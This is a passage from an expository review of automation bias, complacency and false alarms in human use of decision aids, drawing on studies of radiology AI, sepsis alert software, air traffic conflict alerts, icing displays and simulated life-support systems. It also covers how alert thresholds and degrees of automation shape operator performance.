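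The drop of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The researchers did not test how the radiologists performed without the system, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out. If these readers would have chosen the right category 60% of the time on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

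In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, in brain scans from 20 patients. The radiologists read every scan both with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose ten of the scans because the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. They first showed the radiologists five correct examples and told them to look at the software's marks before the original images.

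| Without → with AI | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False marks rated "certainly not present" (of 30 ratings) | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for false marks | 9 → 21 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 6 |
| Aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Specificity per patient | 81% → 66% | 70% → 79% | 88% → 94% |
| Average reading time | 228 s → 164 s | 157 s → 126 s | 154 s → 118 s |

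The software both helped and hurt the inexperienced readers most. They missed nearly a third of the aneurysms without it and found all of them with it, but they also recommended more than twice as many unnecessary MRI scans. With only three readers in each group, the fall in their specificity could be due to chance. The very experienced readers worked 23% faster without becoming less accurate, so we can't infer complacency from speed alone.

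Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. In an experiment, following up a false mark for this reason would look like a commission error, but paying more attention to the scan wouldn't prevent it. Many of those reading the scans also trusted that the makers had tuned the software to catch as many aneurysms as possible, and worried little about any it might miss. The researchers selected scans for true and false marks, not for missed aneurysms, so they could not test whether this confidence led to omission errors.

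### When the software stays silent

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did test this in *Automation bias in action*. Ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with commercial AI software. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The typical reader caught 71% of these cancers (about ten) without the software and 39% (five or six) with it. Matsumoto and colleagues' second radiologist, who missed nearly all the nodules without boxes, was an extreme case of the same problem.

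Eye-tracking gives the attentional account some support. On mammograms with cancers the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort, according to the trade-press report *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the number of cancers caught fell by nearly half. The rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer. Some may have looked at it and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

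Surprisingly, the software's false marks seemed to make readers less likely to raise a false alarm. On 14 healthy mammograms that the software had marked, readers correctly cleared the woman 21% of the time without AI and 39% of the time with it.

One possible explanation is that low suspicion scores reassured readers, as unmarked areas may also have done. The software marked anything that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many of the "false positives" may have had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

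Alternatively, the readers may have adopted a stricter criterion by the second session, which would reduce both false alarms and hits. Every reader used the AI second, so we can't rule this out.

Taken with the aneurysm results, these findings suggest that experience protects people better against false marks than against missing ones. Attention may explain this. A mark draws experts' eyes to a spot, and their training helps them judge it. Without a mark, they may never look closely enough to use that training. Dratsch's experienced radiologists did often accept wrong suggestions, but their system suggested a category for the whole mammogram, which gave them no particular spot to check.

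### Moving towards the machine's number

Advice can also shift a person's judgement without replacing it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a figure already seen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it separately from automation bias. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI system was real, and it did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

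The researchers counted automation bias only when a participant changed a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test.

For anchoring, they started from a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

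A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted its number.

Two invented images show how the weight of advice and the count of automation bias can disagree. On the first, the true figure is 20%, the pathologist's first estimate is 22%, the AI's is 40%, and the pathologist's final estimate is 31%. The weight of advice is 9/18 = 0.5, and the case counts as automation bias because the pathologist's estimate crossed the 25% threshold. On the second, the true figure is 60%, and the pathologist goes from 50% to 40% after the AI suggests 30%. The weight is again 0.5 and the final estimate is further from the truth than the first, but the case doesn't count as automation bias because every figure is above 25%.

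Automation bias in this strict sense occurred in 38 of 560 readings, or about 7%. The 560 include readings on which the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so 7% understates how often wrong advice overturned a right answer when it could have. If only 100 readings had paired wrong advice with a right initial answer, for instance, the rate would be 38%. Comparing the 7% with Dratsch's figure therefore doesn't show that pathologists resist bad advice better than radiologists do.

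The AI also corrected 29 wrong answers, so the switches it prompted did slightly more harm than good at the 25% threshold. But the average error in the estimates fell from about 14 percentage points to 12. An aid can therefore improve people's estimates overall while slightly worsening one decision based on them.

Anchoring was much more common than outright reversals. The average weight of advice was 0.51, using a version of the measure bounded between 0 and 1. A statistical model similarly gave a weight of 0.55 to participants' first estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. People moved towards the AI's number whether it would improve or worsen their estimate, though they moved less when the advice was poor. Those with more years in the job relied on the AI less.

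Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight near one-half is about right for independent, well-meant advice, and that people usually give advice too little weight, around 30%. Determining whether these pathologists gave the AI too much weight requires calculating what an ideal user would do, given how accurate the AI was compared with them.

The experiment also had no second round without AI. People's estimates would have varied somewhat after two weeks anyway, and a first estimate of 24% can easily become 26%, so some of the 38 reversals may have been ordinary inconsistency. The 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence, because a person's new estimate and the AI's estimate both depend on what is in the image and would tend to agree even if the person had never seen the AI's number.

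People also tend to accept mistaken advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of knowing when to reject advice.

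### Does it take several tasks at once?

In the 1993 experiment, people missed the automated routine's failures only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore link complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. But wrong advice also misled many of the radiologists and pathologists, who had only one task.

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera addressed this dispute in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), a review of human factors and healthcare research. They found automation bias in single-task studies too. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, Lyell and Coiera argue that features of the task itself may be responsible, including how hard the aid's output is to verify.

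The effort of checking would explain the difference quite well. Someone with nothing else to do can check a gauge at a glance, but a radiologist checking a suggested BI-RADS category has to do the whole job of reading the mammogram. When there is a second task, checking also takes time away from it, but a difficult check can be enough to discourage people even without one.

Parts of a single task can also compete for attention, such as when a marked spot draws a radiologist's attention away from the rest of the breast. The attentional account can cover these cases if we count other parts of the same image as competing for attention.

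The account could explain any result if stretched that far, since there is always something else to look at. But it still makes a testable prediction that people should catch more of the aid's mistakes when researchers make the output easier to check and keep the number of tasks the same. If people use an easy check no more than a hard one, the effort of checking can't be the main problem.

The disagreement is also partly about terms. The 1993 participants failed to monitor a routine over time, which is complacency. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received a suggestion for every case and gave it too much weight, which is automation bias. Evidence that complacency requires several tasks doesn't show that automation bias requires them too.

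### Do the experiments overstate the problem?

Radiologists in ordinary practice probably don't do as badly as those in Dratsch's experiment. Sánchez points out that the aid was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The ten correct suggestions at the start also misled the radiologists about how accurate the later ones would be.

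But frequent errors could just as well make the effect look smaller. Someone who notices several mistakes in an afternoon has more reason to become suspicious than someone whose system fails once a month. The 1993 participants were better at catching failures when the routine's reliability kept changing. Test sets with many cancers may also make readers more vigilant than they are in routine screening, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, so the results are better evidence of relative effects than of absolute rates.

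The number of incorrect readings depends on how often the aid is wrong as well as how often people accept its wrong suggestions. If inexperienced radiologists behaved in practice exactly as they did in Dratsch's experiment, an aid that was wrong 30% of the time, as in the test, would lead to about 1,800 more incorrect readings per 10,000 than one that was always right. An aid that was wrong 2% of the time would lead to about 120 more. This calculation assumes that radiologists are equally likely to accept a wrong suggestion from either aid, but they could well be more likely to accept one from the more reliable aid.

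The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Taib and colleagues remove one of the objections, because they used mistakes that commercial products actually made, and some of those mistakes still misled people. But both teams selected cases so that mistakes would be common. In the mammography study, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. The readers also had little experience with it, so they hadn't had the months of trouble-free use that the attentional account describes.

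Large trials give a better idea of the overall balance of benefit and harm. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. If radiologists had missed many more cancers because they relied too heavily on the software, more women should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

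In that programme, the radiologists gained at least as much from the software as they may have lost by trusting it too much. But the trial does not show how often they accepted a wrong suggestion, and an unaided reader might have caught some of the cancers that surfaced between screenings.

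## False alarms, missed events and where to set the alert threshold

How closely people check an aid also depends on the kind of mistake it usually makes. Every alerting system has a threshold for raising an alert, much like a human observer's criterion for reporting a signal. Designers of safety systems tend to set it low because missing an emergency seems far worse than raising a false alarm. But when emergencies are rare, a low threshold can make nearly every alert false, and people learn to treat alerts as probably false.

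### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose 50 out of 10,000 patients have a dangerous infection. Detector A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It catches 0.90 × 50 = 45 of the infections, but it raises a false alert for 5% of the 9,950 other patients, or about 498 people. Only 45 of its 543 alerts, or about 8%, are real.

This detector is right about 95% of all patients. But uninfected patients outnumber infected ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the infections do. In general:

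share of alerts that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Medical papers call this share the positive predictive value. If half of the patients had the infection, 95% of detector A's alerts would be real, so a test on such a group would greatly overstate the share to expect on a ward.

Detector B has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

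| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 45 | 40 |
| Missed infections | 5 | 10 |
| False alerts | about 498 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 29% |
| Infections among patients with no alert | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 990 |

Detector B's alerts are more than three times as likely to be real as detector A's, but B misses five more infections. B is also a slightly better detector, with a d′ of 3.17 against 2.93. If the makers raised A's threshold until its specificity reached 99%, A would catch about 36 infections, compared with B's 40.

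Hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can miss many cases even when most of its alerts are false alarms. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested software from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record systems, on 227,091 hospital visits. The software distinguished patients with and without sepsis well, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems. But at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

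The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. If every alert is counted, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. The number falls to between four and eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counts. Anyone comparing two products therefore needs to know whether the makers counted patients or alerts, and over what period.

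### How people adapt to false alarms and misses

In the early 2000s, the researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alerting system. Compliance means acting when the system alerts, and reliance means taking no action when it is silent. In Meyer's analysis, compliance should depend on how often alerts are real, and reliance on how often silence means nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore lower compliance, and misses should lower reliance.

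People who comply less with alerts respond to them slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When people rely less on the system, they keep checking the raw data and have less attention for their other work.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report when the gauge left a safe range, which it did on half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right 60% of the time. Students with the imperfect aids knew which kind of error to expect.

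| Aid | Its record over 80 trials | Students' d′ | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 hits, 40 correct silences | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 hits, 32 misses, 40 correct silences | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 hits, 32 false alarms, 8 correct silences | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Misses lowered only reliance. Students whose aid often missed failures steered worse than those with a perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. But when their aid did alert, they responded just as fast.

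False alarms made students respond less readily to alerts and rely less on the aid's silence. Students whose aid raised many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect aid. They also steered much worse while the aid was silent, although its silence was always correct, so they had no need to watch the gauge. Overall, they detected failures less well than students with no aid.

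Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so they damage trust in the whole system. But the aid alerted on 72 of the 80 trials, so the students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alert, rather than because they distrusted the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because early looks should have made responses faster. The groups were also small, with seven or eight students each in the analysis.

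False alarms aren't always the worse error. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots alerts about nearby aircraft. The pilots monitored traffic and performed a second task better when the system produced four false alarms for every miss than when it produced equal numbers of each. The aid in the gauge experiment was an extreme case because it raised a false alarm on 80% of the trials in which nothing failed.

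### The 70% estimate

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid has to be before it helps. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people using an imperfect aid and people working without one, drawn from 16 studies. They usually scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no clear difference. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability, which crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

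Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with a somewhat different set of studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the interval ran from 39% to 72%. Nearly all the evidence of harm came from two studies by the same research group, one of which was the published version of the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossing point.

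A later laboratory experiment fits either estimate. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, found that aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved people's detection, while an aid that was 60% reliable did not.

A bigger problem is that "reliability" here means percent correct, which is misleading when targets are rare. Detector A is 95% reliable, although 92% of its alerts are false, and a detector that never alerted would be 99.5% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. Its reliability was well above the estimated minimum when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and well below it when they counted none of them.

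The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning about aids whose targets are fairly common. For rare events, nearly any detector would pass, including useless ones. Rein and colleagues looked for a more useful cut-off, based on the share of alerts that are real, but found no clear relationship in the data.

### Alerts in air traffic control and hospitals

Air traffic controllers have an alarm that warns when two aircraft are about to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Many had acted before the alert sounded.

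The difference from the laboratory may arise because controllers watch the traffic continuously and can see the same aircraft as the alarm system, so the alert is a backup that they can judge quickly. The students had to stop steering and do mental arithmetic. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest cry-wolf effect.

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, describe a much worse system in West African airspace. Experts reviewed 315 alerts from 11 months and judged 313 false. In a survey of 26 controllers, 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while the other 27% simply suppressed it. The false alerts caused no recorded incidents, but only two alerts were true, so this is weak evidence of how controllers would respond to a real emergency.

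Clinicians override most alerts about possible drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

A high override rate isn't necessarily a failure, because doctors should override false or irrelevant alerts. If only 8% of alerts were real, a perfect doctor would override 92%. The important measure is how often doctors override alerts they should have followed, and the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies. Only five of the studies looked at what happened to patients. People often blame overrides on "alert fatigue", although Ray and Wilson's (2026) review of earlier reviews found that researchers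 have no clear criteria for deciding when it is present.

Sepsis alerts show that an alert can also be correct but useless. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the older version of Epic's software in two emergency departments. In half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

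Staff responded very differently to a sepsis system called COMPOSER, which produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report that nurses closed only 5.9% of the alerts without acknowledging them. In response to the alerts, nurses most often said they would notify a doctor immediately. While COMPOSER was in use, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with 11.4% projected by a statistical model from earlier data. Other changes at the hospital could have contributed to this difference, since the study had no randomised control group.

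### People miss more when targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In typical laboratory searches, half of the trials contain a target. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to Wolfe's *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

Part of this effect may come from the stricter criterion that suits rare targets. But people may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, which adds misses without making them better at clearing healthy cases.

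*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports a test of the effect in a working clinic. The researchers slipped extra cases into the normal workload of a 14-radiologist practice, which raised the share with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing. Six of the radiologists also read cases in a laboratory session where cancer was common. The radiologists missed more cancers in their normal work than in the laboratory.

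*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) examined prevalence and AI support together. The study used mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and compared the original screening decisions with those of three radiologists. The radiologists read the whole set without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

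| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study without AI, half with cancer | 81% | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study with AI, half with cancer | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

The study radiologists were much more willing to report cancer than the original readers. Nobody had told them how common cancer was, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed. Prevalence can't explain the whole difference, because d′ was also lower. They were different people from the original readers and had no earlier images or patient histories.

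The makers of an AI system, or the hospital using it, may also influence the radiologist's criterion when they choose the AI's threshold. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues set their AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. With the AI's advice, the radiologists became more cautious about recalling women, and their criterion moved towards the AI's. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also detected 23 fewer cancers. Their d′ rose but remained below that of the AI alone. As in several earlier studies, the session with AI always came second, so practice may account for some of the change.

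An aid also makes targets rarer among the cases it doesn't flag. In the infection example, 1 in 200 patients has the infection, compared with 1 in 1,900 of those detector A doesn't flag. If the low-prevalence effect applies to these unflagged cases, a person looking for the aid's misses will find a smaller share of them than they would have without the aid, even if they search conscientiously.

### Setting the threshold and designing the alert

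Considering only the software's output, detector A prevents five misses but produces about 398 extra false alerts. On that basis, it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 80 times as harmful as a false alert. But a hospital should care about the number of infections the staff treat rather than the number flagged.

Suppose staff act on 95% of detector B's true alerts but only 75% of A's, because they have learned that A is usually wrong. They treat 38 infections with B and about 34 with A, so B helps more patients even though it is less sensitive. A would lead to more treated infections only if staff acted on more than 84% of its true alerts. These compliance rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that staff find no infections on their own. A hospital would need to measure how often staff act on true alerts and how many infections they find without them, ideally at several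 thresholds.

A hospital would need to set its alert threshold locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied either number could get far more alerts, or far more missed cases, than it expected.

Designers can sometimes remove false alerts without changing the threshold. In the West African system, 82% of the alerts arose because the software failed to merge two position signals and treated one aircraft as two. Fixing that fault would not reduce sensitivity. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of sepsis alerts, though most of the remaining alerts would be false.

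Graded alerts vary in urgency, so that a weak suspicion interrupts people less forcefully than a strong one. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives figures from a hospital that graded its prescription alerts. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning, and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels differed in how serious the problem was as well as in how strongly the system intervened, so grading may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the 1% rate is a good argument for moving reminders somewhere less intrusive or dropping them.

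Graded alerts can also show how confident the system is. In 1988, Robert Sorkin and colleagues compared a four-level alarm with an on-off one. The four levels helped only when people had a difficult second task. The experiment had just six participants.

Designers can also show the evidence with the alert. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* complained that they had to leave the alert window to review the patient's data. They wanted to assess the patient themselves before following the alert's suggestions, and they often dismissed alerts that conflicted with their judgement or concerned patients already being evaluated for sepsis.

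Experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in 2014 support giving people this access. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm whose alerts were real between 10% and 90% of the time. When they couldn't check an alert, many ignored the alarm if it was usually wrong. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer alerts, even if checking took extra effort. But they began ignoring alerts again when their other task became more demanding, so busy staff need evidence they can take in at a glance.

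## Showing information or recommending an action

When an alert comes with its evidence, the operator must still work out what is wrong and how to respond. Many aids also offer a diagnosis or recommend an action. This usually saves time and prevents mistakes, but operators then skip some of the work that would let them notice when the aid is wrong.

### Four stages of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four stages. The table shows these stages for an aircraft that is picking up ice.

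| Stage | What the system does | What the pilot stops doing |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Measures the ice and displays the readings | Looking out at the wings for ice |
| Analysing it | Reports that the ice is on the tailplane | Working out where the ice is from the way the aircraft handles |
| Choosing an action | Tells the pilot to retract the flaps and pull back | Comparing possible responses |
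| Carrying it out | Moves the flaps and the controls | Flying the aircraft by hand |

A system can also do more or less within each stage. At the third stage, it might list several options, recommend one, or carry one out unless the operator objects. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes systems by their degree of automation, which rises when a system does more within a stage or takes on a later one.

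In this scheme, a diagnosis already automates part of the operator's thinking. A display described as only showing information may be showing a conclusion, which can be wrong.

### Telling pilots where the ice is

Ice on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, can make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. Pilots lower the nose if the wings have stalled and pull back if the tailplane has. They also have little information for working out which has stalled. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explain in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that the sensors then in use mostly detected the ice itself, not its effect on how the aircraft flew.

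Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested two kinds of display for pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that also showed how to respond.

Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when they were correct, but pilots given wrong information did worse than pilots with no aid. Wrong information did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more harm when the kind of icing was unfamiliar. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, the pilots mostly went wrong by following the display even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

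A pilot can obey the instruction "pull back" without thinking about the tailplane, but a pilot who reads "tailplane ice" still has to recall the right recovery and may notice at that point that the symptoms don't fit the diagnosis.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to recommendations in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every recommendation in such work, because no real aid is perfectly reliable. Their results better support comparing the benefit of correct recommendations with the harm of wrong ones.

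### A flight plan with a flaw

Pilots have very little time in an icing encounter, but more when they plan a change of route. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes a study in which 30 airline pilots rerouted flights around bad weather, each using one of three versions of a planning tool. With the simplest, pilots sketched a route on a weather map and the tool calculated its time and fuel. The second version could also find a route on request, within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third had both functions and also suggested a route as soon as the case began.

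The tool treated weather forecasts as certain, so in the third case it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged.

| Pilots out of ten who took | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's route, which was reasonable (case 1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| The more efficient northern route (case 2) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| The poor eastern route (case 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |

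With only ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four in the last row could easily be due to chance. The first case gives clearer evidence of how the tool changed pilots' thinking. Pilots who sketched a route had to zoom in and choose each leg, and at one turning point they could see how close the shorter path came to the storm. Six of the ten stayed further north in case the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who received a complete route looked at it on the national map and decided it was fine.

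"Overreliance" describes the third case poorly. Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of those who only sketched. But several of them rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then returned to the tool's route without examining its risks as closely. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen.

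Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 airline dispatchers to the 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion made early in someone's own evaluation can change both how they assess the situation and which option they pick. The same suggestion might therefore do less harm if it came later.

### Does more automation make errors worse?

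Manzey and colleagues compared three degrees of automation in one task. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule, diagnosing faults and keeping the air breathable during repairs. One group had no aid. The other three had an aid that diagnosed each fault, getting 18 in a row right before it got one wrong. The researchers had trained the students to diagnose faults themselves and had warned them to check the aid.

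| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, with actions carried out on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to order the correct repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The most automated aid gave the best results while it worked. All three groups with an aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for students without one. But when the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students using one followed its advice, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly.

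The degree of automation made no clear difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis, so leaving out the recommendation did not visibly protect them. This seems to conflict with the icing experiment, but the students could take time to check before ordering a repair, while the pilots had to keep a simulated aircraft flying. Groups of 14 are also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

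Eleven of the 18 students who missed the mistake had opened every reading they needed to catch it. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Their answers suggested that some had skipped checks, some had discounted evidence, and some had looked at readings without taking them in.

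The most automated aid had other drawbacks. When checking a diagnosis required trying out the controls, students with this aid skipped more of the steps. After the researchers removed the aids, students from the other two groups kept the oxygen in range better than they had at the start, while those from the most automated group did slightly worse than they had at the start. They could still diagnose faults well, so they lost skill only in the work that the aid had done for them.

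In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the reverse. People using the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and took over better when it failed. That aid acted on its own after a fixed interval unless the operator vetoed it, so accepting its diagnosis quickly saved no time. In Manzey's version, students could move on as soon as they approved. A fixed wait may therefore encourage checking, although Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects make the 2002 results hard to interpret.

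### The overall pattern

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues analysed 18 experiments, including the icing and life-support ones. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, then measured how consistently performance rose or fell with rank, on a scale from −1 to 1. Routine performance tended to improve as automation increased (0.51). But people tended to perform worse when they had to take over from a failed system (−0.34), and to be less aware of the situation (−0.29). The harm appeared most likely when a system went from analysing information to selecting the action.

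These numbers describe how consistent the trends were, not how large, so a designer can't use them to calculate how many extra errors a recommendation will cause. Results from individual experiments also conflicted, as the two life-support results show.

Researchers still disagree about how far the pattern extends beyond the laboratory. Johnson (2025) treats the trade-off as established. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in a complex workplace such as a control room, because such systems behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather study complex settings and derive design principles from the results. A designer who accepts their doubts can still treat the boundary between analysis and action as a good place to test for problems.

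### Why the monitor is badly placed to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators then have to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

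Monitoring a machine is hard because people cannot stay alert for long while watching a display where almost nothing happens. They may also be unable to judge whether the machine is right. If it processes more information than a person can, and faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation. Skills fade without practice. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand knows its recent behaviour, while someone who has been watching a screen has to work it out and may not have time in an emergency. Failures also tend to bring unusual conditions, so the person taking over needs to be more skilled than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

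The loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009 fits this account. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), ice made the speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, while a flurry of warnings made it very hard to tell what was happening. Pilots rarely met stalls because automation normally prevented them. That probably made flying safer overall, but it left this crew with little practice for when the protection failed.

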